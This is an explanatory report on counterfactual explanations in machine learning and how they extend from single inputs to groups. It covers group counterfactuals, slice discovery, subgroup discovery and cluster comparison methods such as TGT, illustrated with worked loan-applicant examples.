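# Region-based explanations: extending counterfactual explanations from single inputs to subgroups of a dataset

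## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why extend it from one input to a group?

Region-based explanations describe how a machine-learning model behaves on part of its data, such as a cluster of similar patients or loan applicants. They belong to explainable AI, which is research on making the outputs of complicated models understandable to the people who build them, audit them or are affected by their decisions. Most of them extend an older and simpler tool, the counterfactual explanation, which deals with one case at a time.

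A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would change a model's output in a specified way. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year, but would have offered it had the income been £45,000. They argue that a modern model may contain millions of interacting parameters, which no lay person could follow, but an applicant can understand, dispute or act on a sentence about income. That sentence describes only the model's behaviour and doesn't claim that a higher income causes people to repay.

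Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, distinguish a counterfactual from a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual is the altered input, here an applicant identical to the real one except for an income of £45,000. The counterfactual explanation is any description of the change.

### Searching for one counterfactual

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $y'$ for the output somebody wants and $d$ for a distance between inputs. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

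$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term is large when the output is far from the target, and the distance is large when $x'$ is far from the original input. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

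Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking income minus one and a half times debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who reaches 30. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 15. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread) and add up the results. If this deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt, raising the score by one point adds 0.1 to the distance through income and about 0.17 through debt, so the search changes only income. For a rise in income of $a$, it minimises $\lambda(a-15)^2 + a/10$, which is smallest at $a = 15 - 0.05/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the rise is £10,000, which is too little for approval. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is £14,500, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is £14,950. As $\lambda$ grows, the counterfactual approaches an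 income of £45,000 with the debt unchanged.

### What makes a counterfactual good

A counterfactual is valid if it receives the desired output. For example, one with an income of £45,000 is valid, but one with £40,000 is not. For a group, validity is the share of people whose counterfactuals are valid, as in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026).

Cost is the size or difficulty of the change, usually measured as a distance. Raising income by £15,000 has a cost of 1.5 on the scale above, and clearing the debt has a cost of 2.5. These figures depend heavily on the scale. If debts in the lender's records varied twice as much, clearing the debt would have a cost of 1.25 and become the recommended change. Wachter and colleagues found a severe case of this problem in data on American law students, where using a plain squared distance gave one student a counterfactual with a grade-point average of −1.6.

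Sparsity is how few features a change alters. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) measure it by counting the altered features. The income-only counterfactual alters one feature. If the lender's analyst had squared the scaled changes before adding them, the search would have replaced this one large change with two smaller ones, giving an income of about £41,030 and a debt of about £7,350. Sums of absolute changes tend to favour sparse answers, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues chose them.

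Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real data. Suppose that nearly everyone in the records who earns over £40,000 owes less than £6,000. An applicant with an income of £45,000 and a debt of £10,000 would then be rare, and advice based on that example may be poor. A counterfactual with an income of £42,000 and a debt of £5,000 is valid and resembles a real customer, but it is at a distance of 2.45 from the original input and changes both features. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates the same trade-off with a short path that leaves the data and a longer one that follows it.

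Researchers measure plausibility in several ways, which may not agree. Liedeker and colleagues use the average distance to the five nearest training examples. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024) estimate how densely real data of the desired class fill each part of the space and require a minimum density. Images show most clearly why plausibility matters. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for the nearest differently classified image is essentially searching for an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible alteration that fools a classifier. The alteration apparently works because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real ones.

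None of the four measures is enough to tell whether people find an explanation good. Liedeker and colleagues compared seven automated measures, including sparsity and distance, with ratings from 167 participants and found generally weak correlations.

### Latent space

Nobody can write down a formula for what real applicants look like, so many methods learn this from data by training an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. The latent space is the space of these codes. Since a code is too short to record every conceivable input, the decoder learns to rebuild the combinations of feature values that occur in the training data.

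In the lender's records, debt falls as income rises, so a single number, or code, might be enough to describe a customer. Suppose a code of 0.2 decodes to an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000, a code of 0.6 decodes to £42,000 and £5,000, and the codes between them decode to points on the straight line between those two. No code decodes to £45,000 and £10,000, so the search cannot propose that odd customer. If we raise the code from 0.2, we reach the lender's threshold at about 0.51, where income is about £39,250 and debt about £6,150.

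*CARLA* (2021) states the general form, which is to find the smallest change $\delta$ to the original code $z$ such that the decoder $g$ produces an input $x' = g(z+\delta)$ that receives the desired output. Methods differ in how they search for $\delta$. According to *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022), C-CHVAE samples codes inside a ball around the original and widens the ball until one of them gives the desired output, while REVISE changes the code by gradient descent, taking small steps in whichever direction most improves the objective.

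Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, compared a simple version of the gradient method, run in a latent space, with searches directly in the features. They used handwritten digits and loans from the company Lending Club. One borrower had a predicted default risk of 98.3 per cent, an income of 88,800 dollars and a loan of 30,000 dollars. Plain gradient descent on the features raised the income to 177,800 dollars and cut the loan to 13,200 dollars. The latent search raised the income to only 99,000 dollars and cut the loan to 22,000 dollars, but raised the credit score somewhat more than the feature search did. On the digits, plain feature search changed 96.9 per cent of the pixels, compared with 29.7 per cent for latent search.

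Those examples are persuasive, but the paper's measure of realism is weak. It scores each feature separately, so it misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as the £45,000 earner who owes £10,000. Even on that measure, a feature search using the scaled distance of Wachter and colleagues nearly matched the latent search on digits (0.1314 against 0.1326). *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, provides better support because it estimates the density of whole inputs. In that benchmark, C-CHVAE combined near-perfect validity with strong plausibility, while some methods that stay closest to the original input produced counterfactuals that may fall where data are sparse.

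Latent search tends to keep counterfactuals realistic but cannot guarantee that they are, as *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues. A small step in the latent code can also change many features at once, so the counterfactuals may be less sparse.

### Why individual explanations do not add up

Suppose the invented lender refuses five people and sends each of them the closest counterfactual.

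| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | £10,000 | 15 | earn £45,000 |
| B | £36,000 | £6,000 | 27 | earn £39,000 |
| C | £40,000 | £16,000 | 16 | earn £54,000 |
| D | £27,000 | £4,000 | 21 | earn £36,000 |
| E | £42,000 | £12,000 | 24 | earn £48,000 |

C gets the highest target, despite already earning more than three of the other four. A person who read only the five letters would see no pattern, although the model is one line of arithmetic. They also would not learn that debt matters, because no letter mentions it. Sparsity is useful in each letter, but here it means that the five together leave out half of the model.

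The law-school data are a more serious example. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance-exam score and race, then looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. For three white students, the change was to an exam score of 34.0, 32.4 or 34.9. For two Black students, it was to a score of 33.5 or 35.8 *and* to being white. The first three explanations alone give no hint that the network uses race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, and that large-scale statistics are likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

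Some of the variety among individual explanations comes from the search for counterfactuals rather than from the model. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with an income classifier, though the work began with dairy farmers who received predictions for several similar sick cows at once. Tom would have crossed the $50,000 line by working 50 hours a week instead of 43, Mary by working 62 instead of 40, and Joe by working 45 instead of 22. But 50 hours would have been enough for all three. The search happened to return 62 for Mary, so a reader can't infer anything about the model from the gap between her figure and Joe's.

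Ley and colleagues doubt that generating thousands of individual explanations and summarising them afterwards would work. They argue that each counterfactual takes a lot of computation, and that a separate direction of change for every input leaves far too many directions for anyone to interpret.

### What a region-based explanation may describe

In this report, a region is a part of the input space or latent space, such as a cluster of applicants, a ball around a latent code, or a box like "income above £50,000 and debt below £10,000". It does not mean a patch of an image, as it often does in computer vision. Region-based explanations describe three different things, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about the model.

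One way to describe a group is to compare it with another. For example, approved applicants might earn £18,000 more on average than refused ones, owe £7,000 less and be six years older. These differences can exist even if the lender's model doesn't use age. The comparison therefore may not show which differences the model uses or where its decision changes.

A counterfactual explanation can also describe a single change shared by a group. For example, if each of the five refused applicants earned £15,000 more, the model would approve all five. Anyone can test this claim about the model by running the altered inputs through it. The change's coverage is the share of the group whose output it alters.

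The remaining kind gives the boundaries of a region in which an answer holds. Every applicant with at least £54,000 and at most £16,000 of debt gets the loan from the invented lender, including future applicants. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines a similar concept, the "global sufficient reason", as a set of feature values that guarantees the model will give an answer other than the one in question. Such a description doesn't include the changes a particular applicant would have to make to enter the region.

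### From one input to all of them

Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues put single-input, group and global explanations into one formula. In simplified notation, the counterfactual for input $n$ is

$$x'_n = x_n + k_n\, d_{g(n)},$$

where $g(n)$ is the group to which the input belongs, $d$ is that group's direction of change and $k_n$ is how far this input must travel along it. If every input has its own direction, the formula yields ordinary single-input counterfactuals. If all inputs share one direction, it yields a global explanation, and anything between is a group explanation.

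A change shared by a whole group can be larger than some members need. The five applicants need income rises of £15,000, £3,000, £14,000, £9,000 and £6,000, or £9,400 on average. One fixed rise must be £15,000 to cover them all, which is five times what B needs. A fixed rise of £9,000 would cover only three of the five. Ley and colleagues reduce this conflict between covering more applicants and keeping the rise small by sharing only the direction ("earn more") and letting the amount vary, but the reader then has to interpret a range of amounts.

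Sometimes no single change works for every input in a group. Amgoud and Cooper prove, for models whose features take finitely many values, that no method can always meet four requirements together: every input gets an explanation, no explanation is empty, inputs with the same decision get the same explanation, and the explanation contains only values that the input lacks. Suppose a lender refuses salaried tenants and self-employed homeowners, and approves everyone else. "Own your home" is not a change for the homeowners, and "take a salaried job" is not a change for the tenants. The opposite changes, renting and becoming self-employed, fail for the same reason. We can still describe a region where applicants are approved, since every salaried homeowner gets the loan, but each kind of refused applicant needs a different change to reach it. If we split the refused applicants by employment,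 each subgroup has a shared change, because the salaried tenants can all buy a home and the self-employed homeowners can all take a salaried job.

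## How is the group chosen?

Splitting the refused applicants by employment gave each subgroup a shared change that worked. A different split might have failed, and even when every split works, the choice affects what a reader learns about the model. Suppose the lender refuses three applicants at branch A, who need income rises of £1,000, £1,000 and £2,000, and three at branch B, who need £5,000, £6,000 and £6,000. One analyst groups these six people by branch, and another groups them by age.

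| Grouping | Rises needed (£000) | Shared rises (£000) | Average per applicant (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| each applicant alone | 1, 1, 2, 5, 6, 6 | none | 3.5 |
| by branch | (1, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 6) | 2 and 6 | 4 |
| by age | (1, 5, 6) and (1, 2, 6) | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| all together | (1, 1, 2, 5, 6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

Both analysts describe the model correctly, and anyone could confirm their figures by running the altered applications through it. But the first reports that one group needs three times the rise of the other, while the second reports no difference. Grouping by age is no better in this case than leaving everyone in one group, and the second report omits the fact that half of the applicants are within £2,000 of qualifying for a loan. Readers of the first report might conclude that the model penalises branch B, but the model may not use the branch at all, since the applicants there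 may just earn less.

### Attributes that the user names

The simplest way to form a group is to pick an attribute, such as branch, sex or diagnosis. Everyone can then tell who belongs, and a regulator can pick the attribute for legal reasons unrelated to the model. This only works if someone knows which attribute matters and the records contain it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but have learned to rely on the chest drain, which doctors typically use in treatment, so they often make mistakes on patients without one. If the records don't show which images contain a drain, nobody can use that attribute to select those patients.

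A named attribute can also be too coarse. In the heart-disease data that Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, use as their opening example, men have a much higher rate of disease than women, but the gap is wider at ages 45 to 55 and narrower at 56 to 62. In their method, DiffSub, the user names two populations and an outcome, and an algorithm searches for a region of the feature space where the outcome differs most between them. It looks for the region $s$ that maximises

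$$G(s)\,E(s) - \lambda\, C(s).$$

Here $E$ measures how far apart the two populations' outcomes are inside the region. $G$ is based on the geometric mean of the shares of the two populations that the region contains. For example, a region with 40 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women has a geometric mean of 20 per cent, and one with no women scores zero. An adjustable exponent on $G$ sets how strongly the search avoids small groups. $C$ is a penalty for how much the outcome still depends on other features inside the region, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Without the penalty, the search might return a region where the men die more often only because they are older. On a benchmark with simulated treatment effects, the error in the estimated effects was 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it.

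Xu and Vreeken compared their method, DiffSub, with ordinary subgroup discovery on records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals. Ordinary subgroup discovery looks for groups whose outcomes differ from everyone else's. It returned patients under 74 without coronary or cerebrovascular disease, who died less often than other patients, but men and women in this group died at about the same rate. DiffSub returned non-Black patients with diabetes but without hypertension or cerebrovascular disease, among whom men died considerably more often than women. The ordinary search did not pick out this group because its overall mortality was not unusually high.

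The same search can audit models. Xu and Vreeken trained two classifiers on the Adult census data, a logistic regression and a more flexible gradient-boosting model, and searched for groups of people on whom their error rates differed. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars, the logistic regression was wrong 20 per cent of the time and the gradient-boosting model 3 per cent. This tells an auditor where the simpler model is unreliable, but not what change to a person's record would alter either model's answer. The gap may be partly due to chance, because the search picked this region from a vast number of candidates. Xu and Vreeken treat such subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

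### Neighbours of one input

Another approach starts from one case and adds the cases most like it. Warren and colleagues' algorithm groups one input with its nearest neighbours among the inputs that the model puts in the same class. They used groups of five. This suits a farmer who wants to know about one sick cow and others like it. The method requires choosing a distance measure instead of naming an attribute, and it assumes that inputs close together on that measure need similar changes.

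Applicants who are close to each other may not need similar changes. Among applicants A to E from the lender's earlier letters, using the same scaled distance as before, A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1.6, yet A needs a rise of £15,000 and B only £3,000. C needs £14,000, almost the same as A, but is the furthest of the four from A, at 2.5. The neighbours also depend on the scale. If debts in the records varied twice as much, A's nearest neighbour would be D instead of B.

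*A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) computes a counterfactual for each input, then clusters the inputs by the direction of the change each one needs. This would separate applicants who need more income from those who need less debt. The six applicants at the two branches all need more income, so they would end up in one group with a shared rise of £6,000. The grouping also depends on which counterfactual the search happened to find for each input.

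### Clusters in a latent space

Distances between raw inputs are of little use for images and text. Two pictures of the same scene, for example, can differ in almost every pixel. Many methods therefore cluster latent codes, and some train the latent space as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. These methods rely on the encoder to place inputs close together when they are alike in the way the user cares about.

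Slice discovery is the best-developed use of this idea. A slice is a set of inputs that share some attribute, and the aim is to find slices on which a model makes unusually many mistakes. *Domino* does this in three steps. An encoder such as CLIP, which places images and text in one latent space, first gives each image a code $z_i$. The algorithm then fits a set of overlapping clusters by maximising

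$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is slice $j$, $y_i$ is the true label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, the labels and predictions drop out and we get ordinary clusters of similar images. As $\gamma$ grows, the slices become more uniform in the kind of error they contain, but the images in them may have less in common. Finally, the algorithm averages the codes in a slice, subtracts the average code of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose own code best matches the result.

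Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. *Domino* found the known slice in 36 per cent of them, compared with at most 23 per cent for earlier methods. This is a real improvement, but *Domino* still missed the known slice in most settings. On natural images, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, for 35 to 41 per cent of slices, depending on the cause of the errors.

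On natural images, the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the known slice was nearly 15 percentage points lower with latent codes from the trained classifier than with codes from outside models. The difference was much smaller where the classifier had learned to rely on a feature correlated with the right answer, probably because its codes recorded that feature. An outside encoder therefore seems better at recovering groups that people recognise, but its clusters reflect similarities that another model learned, and the classifier may not divide the data in the same way.

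A slice such as "collapsed lungs without chest drains" describes where a model makes errors. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which anyone can check with the model alone, finding these errors requires the true labels. To turn the slice into a counterfactual, someone would have to edit a drain into the X-rays and see whether the predictions changed. If the predictions stayed the same, the errors might be due to something else these patients share, such as smaller collapses.

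Slices found in this way can also be hard to describe in words. *GH-ESD* (2025) objects that they correspond to regions of a latent space rather than to concepts people understand. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could draw correct conclusions from such slices. They showed 15 computer-science students sets of photographs on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe the group on which it failed. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on a fresh sample of matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object. The students' descriptions were correct 73 per cent of the time for *Domino*'s slices, 49 per cent for those of another method, PlaneSpot, and 35 per cent for random collections of errors. Only *Domino*'s advantage over the random collections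 was statistically significant.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms select for errors. A slice might contain the snowy street scenes that the detector got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. Three students described each slice, and they agreed on a description for only a quarter of the slices. The sample was small, and the study recruited students for their knowledge of machine learning rather than of the particular task, but the point about selection doesn't depend on either. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one possible remedy, which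 is to have a person confirm whether particular examples belong to a slice while the search is still running.

### The same texts in two latent spaces

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* how much clusters of texts depend on the latent space. They ran texts through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and passed its internal activations to a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a much longer list of numbers. Most of the numbers are zero, and each tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. The list has 65,536 entries, most of them labelled in plain English, so a user can cluster the texts using only the entries that concern tone, for example.

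Jiang and colleagues sorted 1,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into three clusters. With a standard text embedding, a latent code whose entries have no labels, the solutions were grouped by the subject of the problem, namely time and speed, money, and counting objects. A second embedding, which accepts instructions, still grouped them by subject when explicitly instructed to group them by reasoning style. Jiang and colleagues then kept only the 500 entries of the sparse autoencoder whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". This grouped the solutions by how they were written. One cluster contained procedures with words like "first" and "then", another contained arguments linked by "so" and "since", and the third contained more direct solutions.

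To check the descriptions, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model only the three descriptions and asked it to assign each solution to one of them. For the standard embedding, it correctly assigned 42 per cent of the time-and-speed cluster, 94 per cent of the money cluster and 98 per cent of the counting cluster. For the sparse autoencoder, the figures were 75, 55 and 73 per cent. The clusters by style can therefore be described, but their boundaries are unclear. Neither the method nor the standard embeddings recovered the known sentiment and emotion labels in two sets of tweets. Jiang and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with many entries for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness rather than sadness from surprise.

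Both groupings of the solutions are legitimate, like the groupings by branch and by age. But if a model made most of its mistakes on problems about money, probably only the clusters by subject would reveal this.

### Groups learned together with their explanation

An algorithm can also choose the groups so that each has a good explanation. For two groups that each share a rise in income, the best split of the six applicants is by branch, and an algorithm would find it without any record of the branches. The average rise falls from £4,000 with two groups to about £3,670 with three and £3,500 with four, the same as for individual explanations. Adding groups never increases the lowest possible average rise, so these methods need some way to limit the number of groups. In Furman and colleagues' method, a penalty determines the number of groups while the algorithm computes the counterfactuals,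 and a larger penalty gives fewer groups.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what makes a good grouping. It calls the groups cohorts and explains each one by the average importance of every feature to the model's predictions. In an invented example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. A feature is important if a small change to it would alter the prediction. On average across all patients, age matters more. But both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for most other young and middle-aged patients, and neither matters for old patients.

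They ask for five properties:

- **Generalizability**: the explanation of a cohort should be close to the explanations of its individual members.
- **Conciseness**: there should be few cohorts.
- **Disjointness**: the cohorts should occupy separate regions of the feature space. If an algorithm groups people only by the similarity of their explanations, a cohort may contain people with nothing else in common.
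- **Locality**: if two models behave identically inside a cohort, it should get the same explanation for both, whatever they do elsewhere.
- **Stability**: running the method again should give the same cohorts, and adding one person to a cohort should barely change its explanation.

Groups and explanations must be found together because each explanation should be local to its group. Common methods for measuring importance compare an input with samples from the whole dataset, so the model's behaviour elsewhere affects the result. *CohEx* recomputes importance using only the members of a cohort. This changes which people have similar explanations, so the cohorts have to change too. The algorithm alternates between recomputing importance and regrouping people until the fit stops improving, then starts again from other random cohorts and keeps the best result.

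This reduced the locality error on hourly bicycle rental data to 0.50, compared with at least 2.53 for three other methods. However, the cohorts varied from run to run. Meng and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 per cent for identical groupings and about zero for groupings that agree only by chance. *CohEx* scored 41 per cent on the patients, 44 on the bicycles and 33 on images of digits. A method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 47, 100 and 100. A user who ran *CohEx* twice could therefore get two quite different groupings that both fit well.

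The properties also conflict, and researchers disagree about which matter more. Meng and colleagues penalise extra cohorts. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a method for finding error slices, defends a measure that may favour many small slices over a few large ones, because small slices can isolate failures that are hard to see in a broad group. I expect an engineer fixing a model to prefer the small slices and a customer who wants an overview to prefer fewer groups.

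### What a user should be told

Users most need to know what information was used to form the groups. If the lender chose to compare branches before any counterfactuals were computed, the gap between £2,000 and £6,000 is a finding about those branches. If an algorithm sorted the applicants by the rise they needed, a gap between the groups was guaranteed and is not evidence that the model treats two kinds of people differently. Likewise, if an algorithm selected a slice for its errors, the slice's high error rate means little until someone measures it again on new data.

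The user should also know which distance measure or encoder was used, how many groups there are and why, and how closely a second run reproduces the same groups. If a group has a verbal label, the user needs to know how many of its members fit the label and whether the explanation also holds for people who fit it but are outside the group.

For the six applicants, a short note would be enough: "Before the analysis, we chose to group applicants by branch. A rise of £2,000 is enough for everyone at branch A, and £6,000 is enough for everyone at branch B, but individual applicants need between £1,000 and £6,000. If we group the same people by age, both groups need £6,000."

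## How can two clusters in a learned representation be compared?

Once an analyst has chosen the groups, they need to describe how the groups differ. Biologists who study single cells often face this problem. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, train an encoder to compress the measurements into a latent code, often of two numbers, and plot the cells on a map. The clusters on the map tend to correspond to types of cell, but the axes have no biological meaning. To find out what separates two clusters, biologists have to relate the clusters back to the activity of the genes.

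The simplest method is to average each gene within each cluster and subtract one cluster's averages from the other's. Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, use this difference between means as their baseline. For two clusters of retinal cells, Group 3 and Group 17, it gave changes to many hundreds of genes, too many for a person to understand. They then added only the 250 largest changes to cells from Group 3. The encoder placed most of the altered cells outside Group 17, probably because the genes whose averages differ most are not always the ones that most affect the encoder's output. Another method is to test every gene for a significant difference, but with so many genes, a strict test misses real differences and a lenient one returns many false ones. Neither method uses the encoder that produced the clusters.

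Plumb and colleagues' alternative, Transitive Global Translations (TGT), searches for one fixed change to the input features that makes the encoder place the members of one cluster inside another. This is a group counterfactual explanation whose target is a position on the map rather than a classifier's decision. The change applies to the genes themselves, whereas some later methods add a vector to the latent code.

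### From a difference of averages to a sparse change

Write $r$ for the encoder, $X_A$ for the members of the starting cluster, $\bar r_B$ for the average latent code of the target cluster and $\delta$ for the change. Ideally, $r(x+\delta)$ would lie in the target cluster for every $x$ in $X_A$. But the number of points that arrive changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot improve it in small steps. Plumb and colleagues replace it with the average squared distance to the middle of the target:

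$$\frac{1}{|X_A|}\sum_{x\in X_A}\lVert r(x+\delta)-\bar r_B\rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose for the moment that the encoder is linear, so that $r(x)=Mx$ for some matrix $M$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$M\delta=\bar r_B-\bar r_A.$$

The latent code is shorter than the input, so this system has fewer equations than unknowns and infinitely many solutions. The difference between means is one of them, but it usually changes every feature.

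For example, suppose an encoder turns a loan applicant into one number, income minus twice the debt, both in thousands of pounds. The average applicant in cluster A earns 30 and owes 10, which gives a code of 10. The average in cluster B earns 40 and owes 5, which gives 30. The change must raise the code by 20. The difference between means does this by raising income by 10 and cutting debt by 5. Raising income alone by 20 or cutting debt alone by 10 would also work.

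Plumb and colleagues choose among the solutions by adding a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of $\delta$, the sum of the absolute changes. The difference between means has a norm of 15, the income-only change 20 and the debt-only change 10, so the penalty favours the debt-only change. That change alters one feature instead of two, but the resulting applicant earns £30,000 and owes nothing. This applicant doesn't much resemble the average member of cluster B, even though the encoder maps both to the same code.

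The penalty comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long signal from a few measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero. Here, the gap between the two average codes is the measurement and $\delta$ is the signal. The analogy is a good reason to prefer sparse changes, but it doesn't guarantee the method recovers the true difference. For a linear encoder, recovering every signal with $k$ non-zero entries takes at least $2k$ measurements. A two-dimensional map gives only two, which is enough for a change to one gene but not to 250 genes.

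Real encoders are rarely linear, so TGT minimises a more general loss:

$$\lVert r(\bar x_A+\delta)-\bar r_B\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1,$$

where $\bar x_A$ is the average input in the starting cluster and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the changes that survive. In the loan example with $\lambda=8$, the best cut in debt is £9,000 instead of £10,000, and the code stops at 28.

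The loss depends only on the average input. With a linear encoder, this doesn't affect the best $\delta$, because the code of the average input equals the average of the codes. With a nonlinear encoder, the average of several cells may have a code that no real cell has, and a $\delta$ that moves the average correctly may fail for individual cells. So $\delta$ has to be tested on every cell in the cluster.

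### Correctness and target coverage

Plumb and colleagues use two scores for this test. Correctness is the share of moved points that are close to some member of the target cluster. Target coverage, which they call "coverage", is the share of the target cluster's members that have a moved point close by. Two points are close if the squared distance between their codes is at most $\epsilon$. They increase $\epsilon$ until each cluster, compared with itself, scores at least 0.95.

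A change can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose three applicants earn £29,000, £30,000 and £31,000, and the five people in the target group earn £42,000, £44,000, £46,000, £48,000 and £50,000. The encoder returns the income unchanged, and two incomes count as close if they are within £2,000. The group averages differ by £16,000, and adding this to the three applicants' incomes gives £45,000, £46,000 and £47,000. Each of these is close to an income in the target group, so correctness is 100 per cent. But none is close to £42,000 or £50,000, so only three of the five target incomes are covered and target coverage is 60 per cent.

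If we subtract £16,000 from the five instead, they become £26,000, £28,000, £30,000, £32,000 and £34,000. The lowest and the highest fall outside the smaller group, so correctness is 60 per cent and target coverage is 100 per cent. Subtracting a different amount cannot solve this, because a translation moves a cluster without widening or narrowing it. The same problem arises when one cluster is round and the other is long and thin. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more complex transformations, but those are harder to read than a list of changes.

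The two scores swapped when we reversed the direction. This always happens when the encoder is linear and the change used to go back is the exact opposite of the original change. TGT's loss rewards only correctness, but the algorithm trains each pair of clusters in both directions, so it also indirectly rewards target coverage.

### More than two clusters

Twenty clusters form 190 pairs. If an analyst explained each pair separately, the penalty might result in different features for different pairs, and the explanations might contradict one another. For example, the change from A to B might raise income while the change from B to A raised debt. Plumb and colleagues therefore require the changes to be symmetric (the change from B to A is the exact opposite of the change from A to B) and transitive (the changes from A to B and from B to C add up to the direct change from A to C).

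They build in both properties by choosing one cluster as a reference and storing only the changes from it to each of the others, so twenty clusters need 19 vectors. The change between any two clusters is then a subtraction:

$$\delta_{i\to j}=\delta_{0\to j}-\delta_{0\to i}.$$

At each step, the algorithm picks two clusters at random, builds the change between them, measures the loss and splits the correction equally between their stored vectors. If one of the clusters is the reference, the other cluster's vector gets the whole correction. In theory, the choice of reference doesn't affect the best solution.

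Plumb and colleagues demonstrate this on 400 artificial points with four features. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus some noise, which produces four clusters. The feature $x_3$ is pure noise, and $x_4$ is a copy of $x_1$ with a little added noise. Plumb and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional code on these points and compared TGT with the difference between means. The last two rows below are calculated by subtraction.

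| Change | Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | TGT | −1.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0 → 1 | difference between means | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| 0 → 3 | TGT | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 → 3 | difference between means | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |
| 1 → 3 | TGT | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 → 3 | difference between means | 0.00 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

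The true difference between clusters 1 and 3 is an increase of one in $x_2$. TGT identifies the right feature but estimates an increase of only 0.70, and it adds a small increase in $x_1$ that isn't in the data. The penalty probably causes the shortfall. The difference between means is more accurate here, and it is always symmetric and transitive because it only uses subtraction.

Shortening the explanations can also break transitivity. In their experiments, Plumb and colleagues computed the change between each pair of clusters, then kept only its $k$ largest entries. If we keep one entry per pair in the table, TGT's change from 0 to 1 lowers $x_1$ and its change from 1 to 3 raises $x_2$, but its direct change from 0 to 3 lowers $x_1$ without changing $x_2$. An analyst could avoid this by shortening only the stored vectors, but the change between two clusters other than the reference could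 then have up to $2k$ entries.

### Results on real data

Plumb and colleagues tested TGT on the retinal cells and on three small public datasets from the UCI repository, covering iris flowers, houses in Boston and patients examined for heart disease. The encoder was a neural network based on t-SNE, a popular method for mapping complicated data. Ordinary t-SNE can't place a new or altered point on an existing map, which TGT requires. Plumb and colleagues picked out the clusters by looking at the maps.

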